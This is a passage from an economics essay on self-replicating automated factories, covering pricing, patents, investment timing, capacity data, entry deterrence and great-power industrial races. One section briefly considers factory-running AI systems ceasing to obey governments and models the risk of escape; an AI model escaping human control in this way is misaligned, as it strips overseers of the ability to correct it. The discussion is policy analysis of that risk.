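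Coase's remedies include leasing the good, making it less durable, and making a binding promise not to produce more. The promise does little for the seller of a self-copying machine, because the first customer can supply the second. Making the machine less durable doesn't help much either. *Dercuano* suggests aiming for a machine that copies itself in a day and lasts about eight days on average. By the time such a machine broke down, its buyer could have dozens more.

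Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2008) that an innovator can still profit without a patent. Copying takes time, so the first copies are scarce, and buyers will pay for the chance to make and sell more. In a competitive market, the price of the first machine equals the present value of everything it and its descendants will earn.

The value of the first machine depends on the elasticity of demand. Suppose it earns \$100,000 in its first year, copies cost nothing, the machines can work while they copy, and their number doubles every year. At an elasticity of 1, the machines together still earn \$100,000 a year, so with interest at 10 per cent the first machine is worth \$1.1 million. At an elasticity of 0.5, total earnings halve every year, and the first machine is worth about \$183,000. At an elasticity of 2, total earnings rise by 41 per cent a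 year until the price of the output reaches its floor, so the first machine could be worth a great deal. Boldrin and Levine likewise find that faster copying benefits the innovator when demand is elastic.

If machines could not copy themselves and nobody else could copy them either, a machine that earned \$100,000 a year for ever would also be worth \$1.1 million. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ability to copy therefore removes about five-sixths of the machine's value to its seller. The developer would do better to sell a version that cannot reproduce.

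Agriculture has long dealt with self-copying products. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered soybeans that Monsanto had genetically modified to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Monsanto's licence let farmers plant the seed for one season and sell the harvest, but not save any of the harvest for planting. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought this seed for his main crop. For a riskier late-season crop, he bought cheap soybeans from a grain elevator, which sold them mainly for food and animal feed. For eight seasons, he planted these soybeans, sprayed the field with glyphosate and saved seed from the plants that survived.

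Bowman argued that Monsanto had no further claim on beans it had already let onto the market, and that soybeans copy themselves naturally. The Court unanimously ruled against him because a buyer may use or resell a patented product but may not make new ones, and Bowman had controlled the reproduction by planting and tending the crop. The justices noted that without this rule, Monsanto would earn little from its patent after the first sale. They limited the decision to this case, leaving open what happens when a product copies itself outside the buyer's control or as an incidental step in using it for something else.

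The ruling suggests that the developer of a self-replicating factory could sell copies and still have some legal control over what customers did with them. But patents expire, after about 20 years in most countries, and a foreign government could decline to enforce them. A rival's factory would also be harder to inspect than a soybean field. A technical lock might work better. The developer could deliberately sell machines with incomplete closure by keeping back a few essential parts, such as the control chips. Buyers could then copy most of the machine but would have to return to the developer for the rest.

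The simplest way to keep the gains is to keep the machines and sell only their products. Monsanto could hardly have farmed all of America's soybean land itself, but the owner of an automated factory wouldn't need farmers, so this is a strong reply to the ownership problem. However, the owner would still have to sell the appliances, and with no competitor with equally low costs, would limit output to keep the price up. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 2, output would grow 4-fold, compared with 16-fold if competitors had the machines too.

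Before then, the owner could grow by taking customers from existing producers. A firm with 1 per cent of the appliance market could expand a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings, by charging slightly less than \$100, even if total sales never increased. Limited demand would restrain total production, but it would restrain the first firm with the technology much less.

### Why a firm might wait

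Even a firm that expects new capacity to be profitable may gain by waiting to build it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a firm can't get its money back after building, and can learn more about demand by waiting, then building now gives up the chance to avoid a mistake. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open an option value.

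Suppose a plant costs a firm \$100 million to build and has no resale value. In a year, the firm will learn whether the plant can earn \$20 million a year forever or only \$5 million, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and earnings start a year after construction.

- If the firm builds now, it can expect \$12.5 million a year on average. At 10 per cent interest that is worth \$125 million, for an expected gain of \$25 million.
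- If the firm waits, it builds only if the news is good. The plant is then worth \$200 million, for a gain of \$100 million. An even chance of that gain a year from now is worth about \$45 million today.

Although building now looks profitable on average, waiting a year is worth about \$20 million more. The firm starts a year late if demand turns out strong, but it avoids building a plant that would cost twice what it is worth if demand turns out weak.

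The example depends on the plant being useless for anything else. If the firm could always sell it for the full \$100 million, building now would be worth about \$48 million, slightly more than waiting. Machines that can switch to other products keep some of their value when demand for one product is weak, so they weaken the case for delay. This flexibility helps less when demand is weak everywhere, and Dixit and Pindyck point out that a plant's resale price tends to be lowest when its owner would want to sell.

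Self-replication would strengthen the case for waiting in one respect, because machinery would get cheaper. If the same plant cost only \$50 million next year, waiting would be worth about \$68 million. Fast copying also makes it less risky to be short of capacity, because a firm that can double its plant in a year can wait for most of the orders to arrive. If the plant took five years to build, the firm would have to guess demand five years ahead.

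On the other hand, an owner has little reason to wait if a machine is profitable enough to recover its full cost before demand can change. Forethought's simple payback estimate of five months for a robot would allow this, but the argument fits the first machines much better than the later ones.

Competition also makes waiting less attractive, since a rival may take the customers in the meantime. But Dixit and Pindyck find that competing firms should also wait to build until the price is well above cost. New plants soon bring the price down when demand is strong, which limits what each firm can earn, but existing plants stay in place if demand weakens, so their owners bear the full loss.

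In late 2025, 73.1 per cent of manufacturers surveyed by the National Association of Manufacturers, an American trade association, named trade uncertainty as a challenge, more than named any other (*Manufacturers Report a Mixed Outlook in Latest Survey*). This fits the theory, but it does not show that the firms postponed any investment because of the uncertainty.

On this view, firms would still develop machines that can copy themselves, because a small seed costs little compared with a full industry and gives its owner the option to expand later. They would build some machines and leave most of the possible copies unmade until orders justified them.

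### Plants that already stand idle

Firms today have room to produce more without building anything. American manufacturers used 76.0 per cent of their capacity in October 2026, according to Federal Reserve figures in Asianet Newsable's *US Industrial Production Declines 0.4 Percent Amid Utilities Downturn*. The rate for all industry, including mines and utilities, was 76.4 per cent. Manufacturers used an average of 78.2 per cent from 1972 to 2025, with a high of 85.5 per cent in 1988–89 and a low of 63.4 per cent in 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's release from the previous month, *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026).

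These figures may change. *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant* (Chinn, 2026) reported in late November that the Federal Reserve's annual revision cut growth in manufacturing output since January 2025 from 4 per cent to 2.6 per cent. The effect on utilisation depends on how much the capacity estimate also changes.

FRED's *Capacity Utilization* explains that the Federal Reserve defines capacity as the greatest output a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs to operate the equipment, not as what machines could make by running day and night. If manufacturers used all of this capacity, they would produce about 32 per cent more, or four-tenths of a doubling. Some of the slack is normal because demand varies from month to month, and a plant large enough for the busiest months will have idle machines in the others. Only the 2.2 percentage points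 by which utilization falls below its long-run average are unusual.

The definition assumes that inputs are available, so a plant that lacks workers counts as underused in the same way as a plant that lacks customers. The government has to ask plants for the reason. The Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)* describes a survey in which plants report the value of what they produced, what they could produce at full capacity, and what they could produce in a national emergency. They also report why they are operating below full capacity. The survey's sponsors are the Federal Reserve and the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply organisation, which uses it to judge whether industry could meet an emergency.

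*Looking for Shortages of Skilled Labor in the Manufacturing Sector* (Stahl and Morin, 2013) lists every answer a manager can choose, and the answers cover both sides of the dispute about what limits industry. Some concern the market: insufficient orders, enough finished goods already in stock, or "Not most profitable to operate at capacity". Others include a shortage of local workers or skills, materials, fuel or storage, and limits on equipment. The Federal Reserve uses the answers to distinguish supply bottlenecks from weak demand, according to a notice from the American Economic Association about extending the survey.

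A plant with too few orders could make more but chooses not to. At the price it now charges, it would have no use for another machine, however cheap. Managers who report insufficient orders are describing demand at that price, though, and a much cheaper product might bring in many more orders. Managers can also select every reason that applies, so a plant may lack both customers and skilled workers, and the answers don't show which shortage matters more.

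Steel shows more clearly how firms respond when orders improve. American mills ran at 83.5 per cent of capacity in the week ending 21 November 2026, up from 75.4 per cent a year earlier, and weekly output rose by 11.6 per cent over the year, according to SteelOrbis' *US raw steel production increases by 2.2 percent* (2026). Dividing output by the utilisation rate shows that capacity grew by less than 1 per cent, so the mills met nearly all of the extra demand with equipment they already had.

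Manufacturers as a whole also plan production around expected sales. In May 2026, the firms that answered NAM's survey expected sales to grow by 3.3 per cent over the next 12 months and production by 3.0 per cent (Bloom and Green, 2026, *Manufacturers' Outlook Survey*).

Consumers are not the main buyers behind recent industrial growth. In the Federal Reserve's October release, output of consumer goods fell 0.1 per cent in the year to September, while output of business equipment rose 6.7 per cent and that of semiconductors and related components rose 19.9 per cent. In RTTNews' *U.S. Industrial Production Unexpectedly Drops 0.4% In October* (2026), Bernard Yaros of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics attributed continued gains in many durable-goods industries to AI construction and federal defence spending. Industry can therefore grow for a time while consumer purchases stand still, although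 demand for chips and servers depends on demand for the goods and services they help produce.

### Building more to keep rivals out

The arguments so far assume that a firm builds capacity in order to use it. A firm might also build extra capacity to keep a competitor out, as Michael Spence proposed in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977). In his model, an established firm keeps spare capacity that it could use if a newcomer arrived, driving the price too low for the newcomer to recover its costs.

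Avinash Dixit objected in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) that this threat might be a bluff. Once the newcomer has arrived, flooding the market also hurts the established firm, which may prefer to leave the spare machines idle. Extra capacity deters a newcomer only if the established firm would want to use it after the newcomer entered. A firm that has already paid for its machines has some reason to use them, because the price only has to cover the cost of running them.

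Suppose the price of a product, in dollars, is 100 minus the number of units sold. Each unit costs \$30 in capacity and \$10 in operating expenses. If no other firm could enter, the established firm would make the most profit, \$900, by selling 30 units at \$70 each. A newcomer has the same costs but must first spend \$150 to enter.

If the established firm has built capacity for 30 units, the newcomer can sell 15. The price falls to \$55, and the newcomer makes \$225 on its sales, or \$75 after the \$150 cost of entering. It enters, and the established firm's profit drops to \$450. If the established firm has built capacity for 36 units instead, the newcomer does best by selling 12 units at \$52. That would earn it \$144, less than the cost of entering, so it stays out. The established firm then sells 36 units at \$64 and makes \$864.

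Building ahead is clearly worthwhile here, but it adds only a fifth to capacity. Beyond 36 units, more machines would lower the established firm's profit without keeping anyone else out. The firm also can't credibly threaten to run more than 40 units, because it would never want to do so if the newcomer did enter. Against 40 units the newcomer could still make \$100, so no amount of capacity would deter it if entering cost less than that.

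Deterrence therefore works when the established firm is there first, rivals can see its capacity, entering the market is expensive, and the machines have no better use elsewhere. Self-replicating factories would meet some of these conditions better than others. They would need little labour, so their owners would already have paid most of the cost and would have reason to keep producing even at low prices. But if the factories could easily change products, an owner might respond to a new competitor by moving them to another market. And if a rival could buy or steal a small seed, entering might cost very little.

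Dixit's objection applies with more force to an owner who hopes to deter rivals by being able to copy machines quickly, without building the copies. In the example, once the newcomer had entered, a firm that had not yet built its machines would compare the new, lower price with the full \$40 cost per unit and choose to make only 20 units. Because the newcomer would know this, a firm with a short lead could have a reason to build before rivals arrive, even though it could build quickly later.

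A firm might also build to outlast rivals already in the market. If it has lower costs or more money, it can sell at prices its competitors can't survive, then raise them after the competitors close. This pays only if the competitors stay closed long enough for the firm to recover its losses. Industries have overbuilt, as solar panel makers did recently, but a closed steelworks can take years to replace, while a competitor with a seed and a one-year doubling time could be back soon after prices rose. A firm can more easily keep its advantage by controlling things its rivals can't copy, such as ore deposits, land and grid connections, and it can buy those without building factories to use them.

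## The view that rivalry between states will decide

A firm that floods its own market loses money, but a government may want factories whose output nobody buys. It can pay for them out of taxes and use them to make weapons, or to make more machines so that it could produce far more weapons later. Some writers therefore expect consumer demand to matter little. They think that once one state turns automated industry into military strength, others will have to follow.

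Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that with automation, population would no longer limit it. An automated economy would need no workers to make weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a much larger one without it. He also thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base.

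Demand for weapons need not run out as consumer demand might, because a weapon's value depends on what rival states own. A household has no use for a third refrigerator even if all its neighbours have three, but a state may want its ten-thousandth drone because its rival has ten thousand. This also means that neither state would need many drones if neither had any.

### How much faster a state grows by consuming less

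In part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares two countries that start with equal industries. Either could grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. One of them does, while the other consumes half of its output and grows at 0.4 a year. After $t$ years, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{e^{0.8t}}{e^{0.4t}} = e^{0.4t} ,$$

which is about 2.2 after two years and 7.4 after five. The country that consumes half has itself more than doubled its industry in two years, much faster than any large economy grows today, and has still fallen far behind.

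This comparison assumes that both countries already have the right mix of industries for fast growth. Part 2 of the series starts from today's American economy, which makes too few machines and too little metal. It also requires consumption to stay at or above its present level. Binder uses energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size. The figures below assume that plants run day and night and that new equipment starts working immediately.

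| Share of output invested | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 30 per cent | 3.8 | 6.6 |

A country that invests half its output reaches the first doubling only about ten weeks after one that invests all it can. Binder explains that saving more than about 70 per cent does not speed up the transition further, because the industries that make machines can expand only at a limited rate. If a country invests 20 per cent, close to what the United States invests now, the first doubling takes almost six years. A state would therefore fall behind in the early years mainly if it kept consuming as much as it does today; consuming half its output would slow it little until later.

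### When restraint is stable

Binder also argued, in an interview with Forethought, that competition makes restraint unstable when it means accepting low growth. Whether that is true depends on what each state stands to gain and lose.

Suppose two equal states can each either hold back, letting industry follow what consumers buy, or expand as fast as possible, which costs $C$. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both expand, neither gains on the other and each gets $-C$. If only one expands, it gains an advantage worth $G$, for a net payoff of $G - C$, and the other loses $L$. The table shows what happens when $C$ is 3.

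| Payoffs | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ and $L$ both exceed $C$ | $G=8$, $L=10$ | Both expand, though both would be better off if neither did |
| Only $L$ exceeds $C$ | $G=1$, $L=10$ | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Only $G$ exceeds $C$ | $G=8$, $L=2$ | One expands and the other lets it |
| Neither exceeds $C$ | $G=1$, $L=2$ | Both hold back |

Mutual restraint is stable only if $G$ is smaller than $C$. If being ahead is worth more than it costs, a state will expand even when it is certain its rival won't. When $L is also large, this is the prisoner's dilemma, which is roughly the situation Binder has in mind.

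A state that has no wish to dominate anyone may still expand because it fears falling behind. If it thinks its rival will expand with probability $p$, it does better to hold back only when

$$p < \frac{C-G}{L-G} .$$

With $G=1$ and $L=10$, a government can tolerate a 22 per cent chance that its rival is expanding. If falling behind would be three times as bad ($L=30$), it can tolerate only a 7 per cent chance. Fairly mild suspicion could therefore lead two peaceful governments into a race.

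In many repeated games, players cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating. A state could hold back from expanding for as long as its rival did, and expand if the rival started. This would keep the rival's relative lead from growing, but wouldn't reduce it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If the slower country in Binder's comparison began reinvesting everything after two years, it would remain at 45 per cent of its rival's size. It would have to respond within three months to keep the rival's lead below 10 per cent. The threat to respond is therefore a weaker deterrent than it would be if the late starter could catch up.

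### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode from January 2026, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. They also discuss whether such regimes could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to develop human-level AI.

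An authoritarian government could plausibly have such an advantage. It can hold down consumption without facing an election, seize land for mines and power stations, and ignore objections to pollution. Its state banks can lend to factories that no private investor would finance. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes China's economic strength as resting on dense industrial networks that can expand quickly, not on financial returns or consumption-led growth.

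Authoritarian governments have often been bad at working out what people want to buy. A reader of the Forethought episode pointed out that an AI system might calculate the resources needed to make a chair, but that finding out what each person would pay for one would be much harder. This matters less when a state wants steel, power stations and drones, because the state is the customer. Authoritarian states may also be able to innovate. Lind (2025) notes in *How China achieved innovation without freedom* that China has become one of the world's ten most innovative economies, though the consensus among Western scholars a decade ago was that authoritarian rule and innovation were incompatible.

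Binder's transition figures suggest that authoritarian states' advantage in saving would be limited at first. A democracy that raised investment to half of output would be nearly as fast as a dictatorship that allowed no increase in consumption. Reaching half would still be hard for an elected government, and democracies have come closest to it in major wars. Quick permission to build may matter more than saving, since half-year delays in bringing new capital into use raise the shortest doubling time in the table from 2.4 years to 4.1. Much of the authoritarian advantage would disappear if democracies approved power stations and factories quickly.

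Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If that is right, the factor of 2.2 in Binder's comparison would be decisive. But a larger economy isn't necessarily more technically advanced. China's economy is many times the size of South Korea's, and China isn't decades ahead of it in technology. A state that doubled its industry by copying existing factories would have more weapons of the kinds it already knew how to make. To gain a technological lead, it would also have to use some of that industry for research and keep its rivals from copying the results.

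### Reasons for a state to hold back

Governments have several reasons not to expand, and any that raises $C$ or lowers $G$ can help keep two states holding back when both already are. Once a state knows its rival is expanding, $G$ no longer matters, because matching the rival won't put the state ahead. The state will then hold back only if $C$ exceeds $L$.

#### Consumption forgone

Using machines to build more machines means making fewer things for people to enjoy, and the loss looks larger when factories could make almost anything. A government might reasonably decide that its citizens would prefer houses to an industrial lead they will never use. But the sacrifice would be short if industry grew as fast as Binder calculates. Suppose the faster country in his comparison consumed nothing for two years and then consumed half its output, as its rival does. It would make up all the consumption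 it had missed within another 11 months. Nobody could live on nothing for two years, but in Binder's transition model, which protects present living standards, countries that save 60 to 80 per cent also overtake low savers in consumption within a few years.

Having less to consume is therefore a weak reason for a state to hold back while a rival expands, though it is a stronger one for a government that expects to lose an election before the benefits arrive.

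#### Weapons and machines that become obsolete

A drone built today may be useless against the electronic defences of five years from now. In an economy that doubles every year, a state would also make about as many weapons in the latest year as in all earlier years combined, so an old stockpile would add little. These are good reasons for a state to wait before building weapons, even during a race, as long as it keeps enough ready to survive a first attack.

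Factories are different because they can multiply before they go out of date. If machines become obsolete after five years but industry doubles every 14 months, a factory and its copies will have grown about 20-fold by then. Binder notes that much of the depreciation in official statistics is obsolescence, not physical wear, so his growth rates already account for obsolescence at today's pace. Much faster technical progress could shorten machines' useful lives, but it could also make new ones better at copying themselves. A state that knew its rival was expanding would have reason to build factories first and put off building most of its weapons.

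#### Nuclear deterrence

A state that can destroy its enemy's cities after suffering a nuclear attack doesn't need to match its enemy's industry to survive. The American economy is several times the size of Russia's, yet Russia can still deter an American attack. Nuclear weapons therefore lower both $G$ and $L$, even when the rival is already expanding. For the few states that have them, deterrence is probably the best reason to stay calm about a rival's factories.

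Nuclear deterrence could fail if the extra output went into missile defences or into finding submarines. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast episode from November, covers the space-based interceptors planned for America's Golden Dome missile shield and whether dominance in space could break deterrence. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it. A rival planning its own defence could hardly rely on that restraint.

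Deterrence also protects some interests better than others. Few governments would risk nuclear war over a shipping lane or a distant ally, so a larger conventional force could still decide disputes over them. If deterrence lowers $L$ below $C$ while $G$ stays high, one state may expand because it expects the other to tolerate it, and it could then surge ahead without an arms race.

#### Provoking a preventive attack

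Rapid expansion by one state could frighten a rival into attacking while it still has a good chance of winning. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined industry. Two equal states would start with an even chance. If only one expands, as in Binder's comparison, the other's chance falls to 31 per cent after two years and 12 per cent after five. The expanding state might promise never to use its strength, but its rival would have no way to enforce that promise later. The rival might prefer a lesser attack, such as sabotaging chip plants by cyberattack, to war.

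The risk of provoking a rival into a preventive war can be a strong reason for a state not to expand first. This reason is much weaker once the rival has begun expanding, because holding back then shifts power in the rival's favour. Nuclear weapons also weaken it, because they make a preventive war too dangerous for either side to start.

#### Domestic opposition

Citizens might resist the mines, power lines and unemployment that come with automated industry. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, asks whether democratic institutions could cope with growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year and double-digit unemployment. Governments that fear for their survival may slow growth even if faster growth would strengthen the country.

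A known rival helps a government override such opposition in the name of national security, but doesn't end it. In November 2026, with the United States and China openly competing over AI, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari still called for Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Opposition may also lose its force in the longer run. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lived off automated industry would need them for neither, and might be able to ignore them, as rulers with oil wells often can now.

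#### Losing control of automated industry

A government might also fear that the AI systems running its factories would stop obeying it, or that a small group of officials would use them to seize power. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

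A state may still have this fear after learning that a rival is expanding, because matching the rival would not remove the danger and would probably add to it. Suppose each state's automated industry has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, independently of the other's, and either escape would be disastrous for both states. The first state to expand raises the total risk from zero to 10 per cent, and the second raises it to 19 per cent, so the second has nearly as much reason for caution as the first. If the chance were 80 per cent, the second state would raise the total only from 80 to 96 per cent, and might conclude that its own restraint made little difference.

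The danger will restrain governments only if they believe in it and fear it more than they fear a stronger rival. At the November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but added that it had some bad elements and needed watching. An authoritarian ruler may worry more about a coup by whoever controls the machines. Either kind of government could expand more slowly and keep people in key positions, which would make sense in the early years if moderate restraint reduces their speed as little as Binder's transition figures suggest.

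### Could states agree to limit industrial growth?

An agreement would help most when states fear falling behind but have little wish to get ahead, because inspections could then reduce the suspicion that pushes them to expand. If the benefits of being ahead outweigh the drawbacks, the agreement would also need a penalty for cheating.

The parties would first have to choose something to limit. A cap on weapons would not be enough, because a flexible factory could switch from making tractors to making tanks. A cap on the reinvestment share would depend on national accounts, which a government can falsify. Physical quantities such as electricity, steel and cement would be harder to hide, and inspectors could check many large plants by satellite. Energy is the most promising of these, because every industry needs it and Binder finds that it grows relatively slowly. Inspectors would still have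 trouble telling a housing boom from preparation for war, because both use a lot of steel, cement and power.

Small violations might be less dangerous than they sound. Suppose a state hides 1 per cent of its industry and lets it grow at 0.59 a year, Binder's rate for an automated economy running at emergency levels with construction delays. The hidden part would take almost eight years to reach the size of the state's entire industry at the start, and it would need more and more land and power as it grew, so inspectors wouldn't have to find it in the first year. An open withdrawal would be harder to deal with, since the state would start expanding with all of its factories.

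Inspections inside the plants would reveal more, but few governments would let a rival study their production methods. In an April 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt discuss automated arms inspection, which would verify compliance without revealing confidential information. An AI inspector might report only whether a plant's output was below the agreed limit. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which may be as hard as trusting each other.

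Even a well-verified agreement between the United States and China might not be enough. Binder points out that the two would also have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems, even though any country that allowed them could become vastly richer within a few years. He concludes, "Someone would say yes." He has a point, but a small country starts with a small industry, and the two largest economies could probably restrict its access to chips and machine tools for some time.

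The choice of limit would also decide who stayed ahead. A limit that held every country to the same growth rate would preserve the present ranking, while one that held them to the same total would require the larger economy to wait for the others to catch up. China is already suspicious about this. A Chinese commentator quoted in Asia Times said that Washington was using the AI talks to promote rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage.

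Those talks do not deal with industrial growth. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists the shared concerns as hacking, biological weapons, AI agents that escape control, military use and mass surveillance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November meeting to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

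According to *China US launch AI dialogue*, earlier talks between the United States and China in May 2024 led to an agreement later that year on human control of nuclear weapons, but two years followed without formal discussion of AI risks. Limits on industrial growth would require far more than these understandings, because both governments would have to give up output and admit inspectors. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as calling even an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

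## Would satisfied consumers bring growth to a stop?

A government that wants weapons can keep factories busy whatever its citizens buy. Without such a customer, private owners would have to decide whether more machines were worth having when households wanted little more. People who expect growth to stall for lack of buyers make three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. They may mean that people eventually have enough of a particular product, such as light bulbs, that they eventually have enough of everything, or that they still want things but can't pay for them because machines have taken their jobs.

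### Machines that only make machines

Economists were arguing about this more than a century ago. The Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky held that an economy could keep expanding even if workers consumed less, as long as owners invested enough of their profits in new capacity. Industry could use coal and steel to produce more coal and steel without anyone consuming more food or clothing. He saw nothing absurd in this because he thought the purpose of capitalism was profit, which made steelmaking as sound a business as baking bread if it was profitable.

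Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist writing in 1913, thought such growth was impossible because owners would see no final buyer for the extra goods and therefore no reason to invest. She concluded that capitalism had grown only by selling to people outside it, such as peasants and people in poorer countries, and could not keep growing once it had absorbed them.

The Polish economist Kalecki (1971), in an essay first published in 1967, found serious mistakes in both arguments. Tugan-Baranovsky had shown that the economy can sell everything it makes if investment is large enough, but not why owners would invest that much. Luxemburg had treated owners as if they decided together, when each decides alone. Kalecki remarked that if they did decide together, they might buy each other's machines, as Tugan-Baranovsky described.

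Kalecki's example shows how easily this kind of growth could break down. Capital grows by 4 per cent a year and wears out at 3 per cent, so owners have to invest 7 per cent of it annually. If capital is 100 and investment is always a fifth of income, then investment is 7 and income is 35, which is as much as the factories can produce. Sales keep pace with capacity, so owners keep investing.

Suppose owners become slightly more cautious and invest 6 instead of 7. Firms that build machines lay off workers, who then buy less, and profits also shrink, until income has dropped to 30. A seventh of the factories' capacity now has no customers. Owners who see this want to invest even less than 6, and the slump gets worse. Growth stopped because investors lost confidence, not because consumers had everything they wanted, and no automatic force restarts it. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022)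 similarly reads Luxemburg as a theorist of too little investment rather than too little consumption.

Kalecki thought technical progress could restart investment. An owner with new machines expects an advantage over owners with older ones, so some will invest even when total sales are flat. He added that this would not necessarily keep every factory busy. Very fast progress after automation could give owners many such reasons to invest, although much of the new investment would then go toward taking customers from older factories.

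The other remedy was Luxemburg's outside buyers, but she had overestimated how much they could help. If a country sells cloth abroad and spends the proceeds on foreign wheat, its producers as a whole have gained no customers. Only an excess of exports over imports absorbs a surplus, and foreigners can buy more than they sell only if they borrow or sell assets. Kalecki also counted government arms purchases as an outside market, provided the government paid for them by borrowing or by taxing profits, since a tax on workers would just reduce what workers bought.

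*Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) connects Kalecki's argument to a modern growth model. In this model, firms invest only to meet the sales they expect. Some spending, $Z$, neither depends on current income nor adds to capacity. Examples are government purchases and what households buy on credit. People spend a share $c$ of their income on consumption, and each unit of yearly output requires $v$ units of capital. If sales grow at rate $g$, firms have to invest $vgY$ to keep up. Leaving out taxes, imports and wear,

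$$Y = cY + vgY + Z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Y = \frac{Z}{1 - c - vg} .$$

In the long run, $g$ settles at the growth rate of $Z$. If $c = 0.5$ and $v = 1.2$, the economy could grow by up to about 42 per cent a year, but if $Z$ grows by only 3 per cent a year, so does the economy. If $Z$ grows by 40 per cent a year, the economy does too, and $Z$ makes up only 2 per cent of output. A small customer could therefore sustain rapid growth in a much larger industry, but only by increasing its purchases by 40 per cent every year.

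The model's weak point is its assumption that firms invest only to meet expected growth in sales. This leaves out the reason Kalecki himself gave for investment, which is that firms want to get ahead of rivals with better machines. The model is still a useful corrective to growth rates based on engineering alone, because it shows how factories that could double in under two years might end up growing at 3 per cent.

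### Choosing between more now and more later

Mainstream growth theory starts instead with what people would want. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a society should save if it cares about its consumption in every future year. His rule depends on three numbers. The first is the von Neumann growth rate, $\lambda$. The second, $\rho$, is the rate at which people discount later enjoyment merely because it is later. The third, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the value of one more unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent.

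Suppose the society gives up a unit of consumption today and invests it. The return over a year is $\lambda$. But if consumption is growing at rate $g$, people will be richer next year, so each unit will be worth less to them by $\rho + \eta g$. Saving more is worthwhile until the two are equal:

$$\lambda = \rho + \eta g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\eta} .$$

If $\rho$ is small, the society reinvests about $1/\eta$ of the output left after replacing what wears out. Most estimates of $\eta$ lie between 1 and 2. *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), a survey of more than 200 economists by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, found an average answer of 1.35. The table sets $\lambda$ to 0.59, which is Binder's emergency rate with construction delays, and $\rho$ to 0.02.

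| $\eta$ | Share reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 per cent | 0.57 | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 48 per cent | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| 5 | 19 per cent | 0.11 | 6 years |
| 10 | 10 per cent | 0.06 | 12 years |

With ordinary estimates of $\eta$, consumption slows growth but doesn't come close to stopping it. In Binder's example of an economy that reinvests half its output, consumption doubles every 20 months along with the rest of the economy, so after ten years people would consume 64 times as much as at the start.

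It is hard to picture what anyone would do with 64 times as much, and a constant $\eta$ hides the difficulty. It means that a billionaire values another 1 per cent on the same terms as a shop assistant does, so nobody ever has enough. To allow for satiation, suppose instead that the value of extra consumption falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some level $B$. Then

$$\eta = \frac{C}{B - C} ,$$

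where $C$ is current consumption. At half of $B$, $\eta$ is 1, and the society reinvests nearly everything. At nine-tenths of $B$, it is 9, and growth has slowed to about 6 per cent a year. At 99 per cent, growth is about 0.6 per cent. Satiation in this version ends growth gradually, without a slump, because people choose to enjoy what they have instead of building more.

The Ramsey rule also assumes that owners invest whatever people don't consume. It describes a planner, or households with perfect foresight, and leaves out firms that postpone building factories because they have no orders, so it can't be used to rebut Kalecki. Binder himself is wary of using it for a transition this fast. An arms race could push saving far above the level the rule prescribes, and attractive new consumer goods could pull it below.

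### When income goes to people who already have enough

Full automation would also change who has the money. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner is full after 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When automatic nets replace the fishermen, they switch to picking coconuts, and everyone may be better off because fish is cheap. Then a machine replaces the coconut pickers too, so the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners still want only 200 between them.

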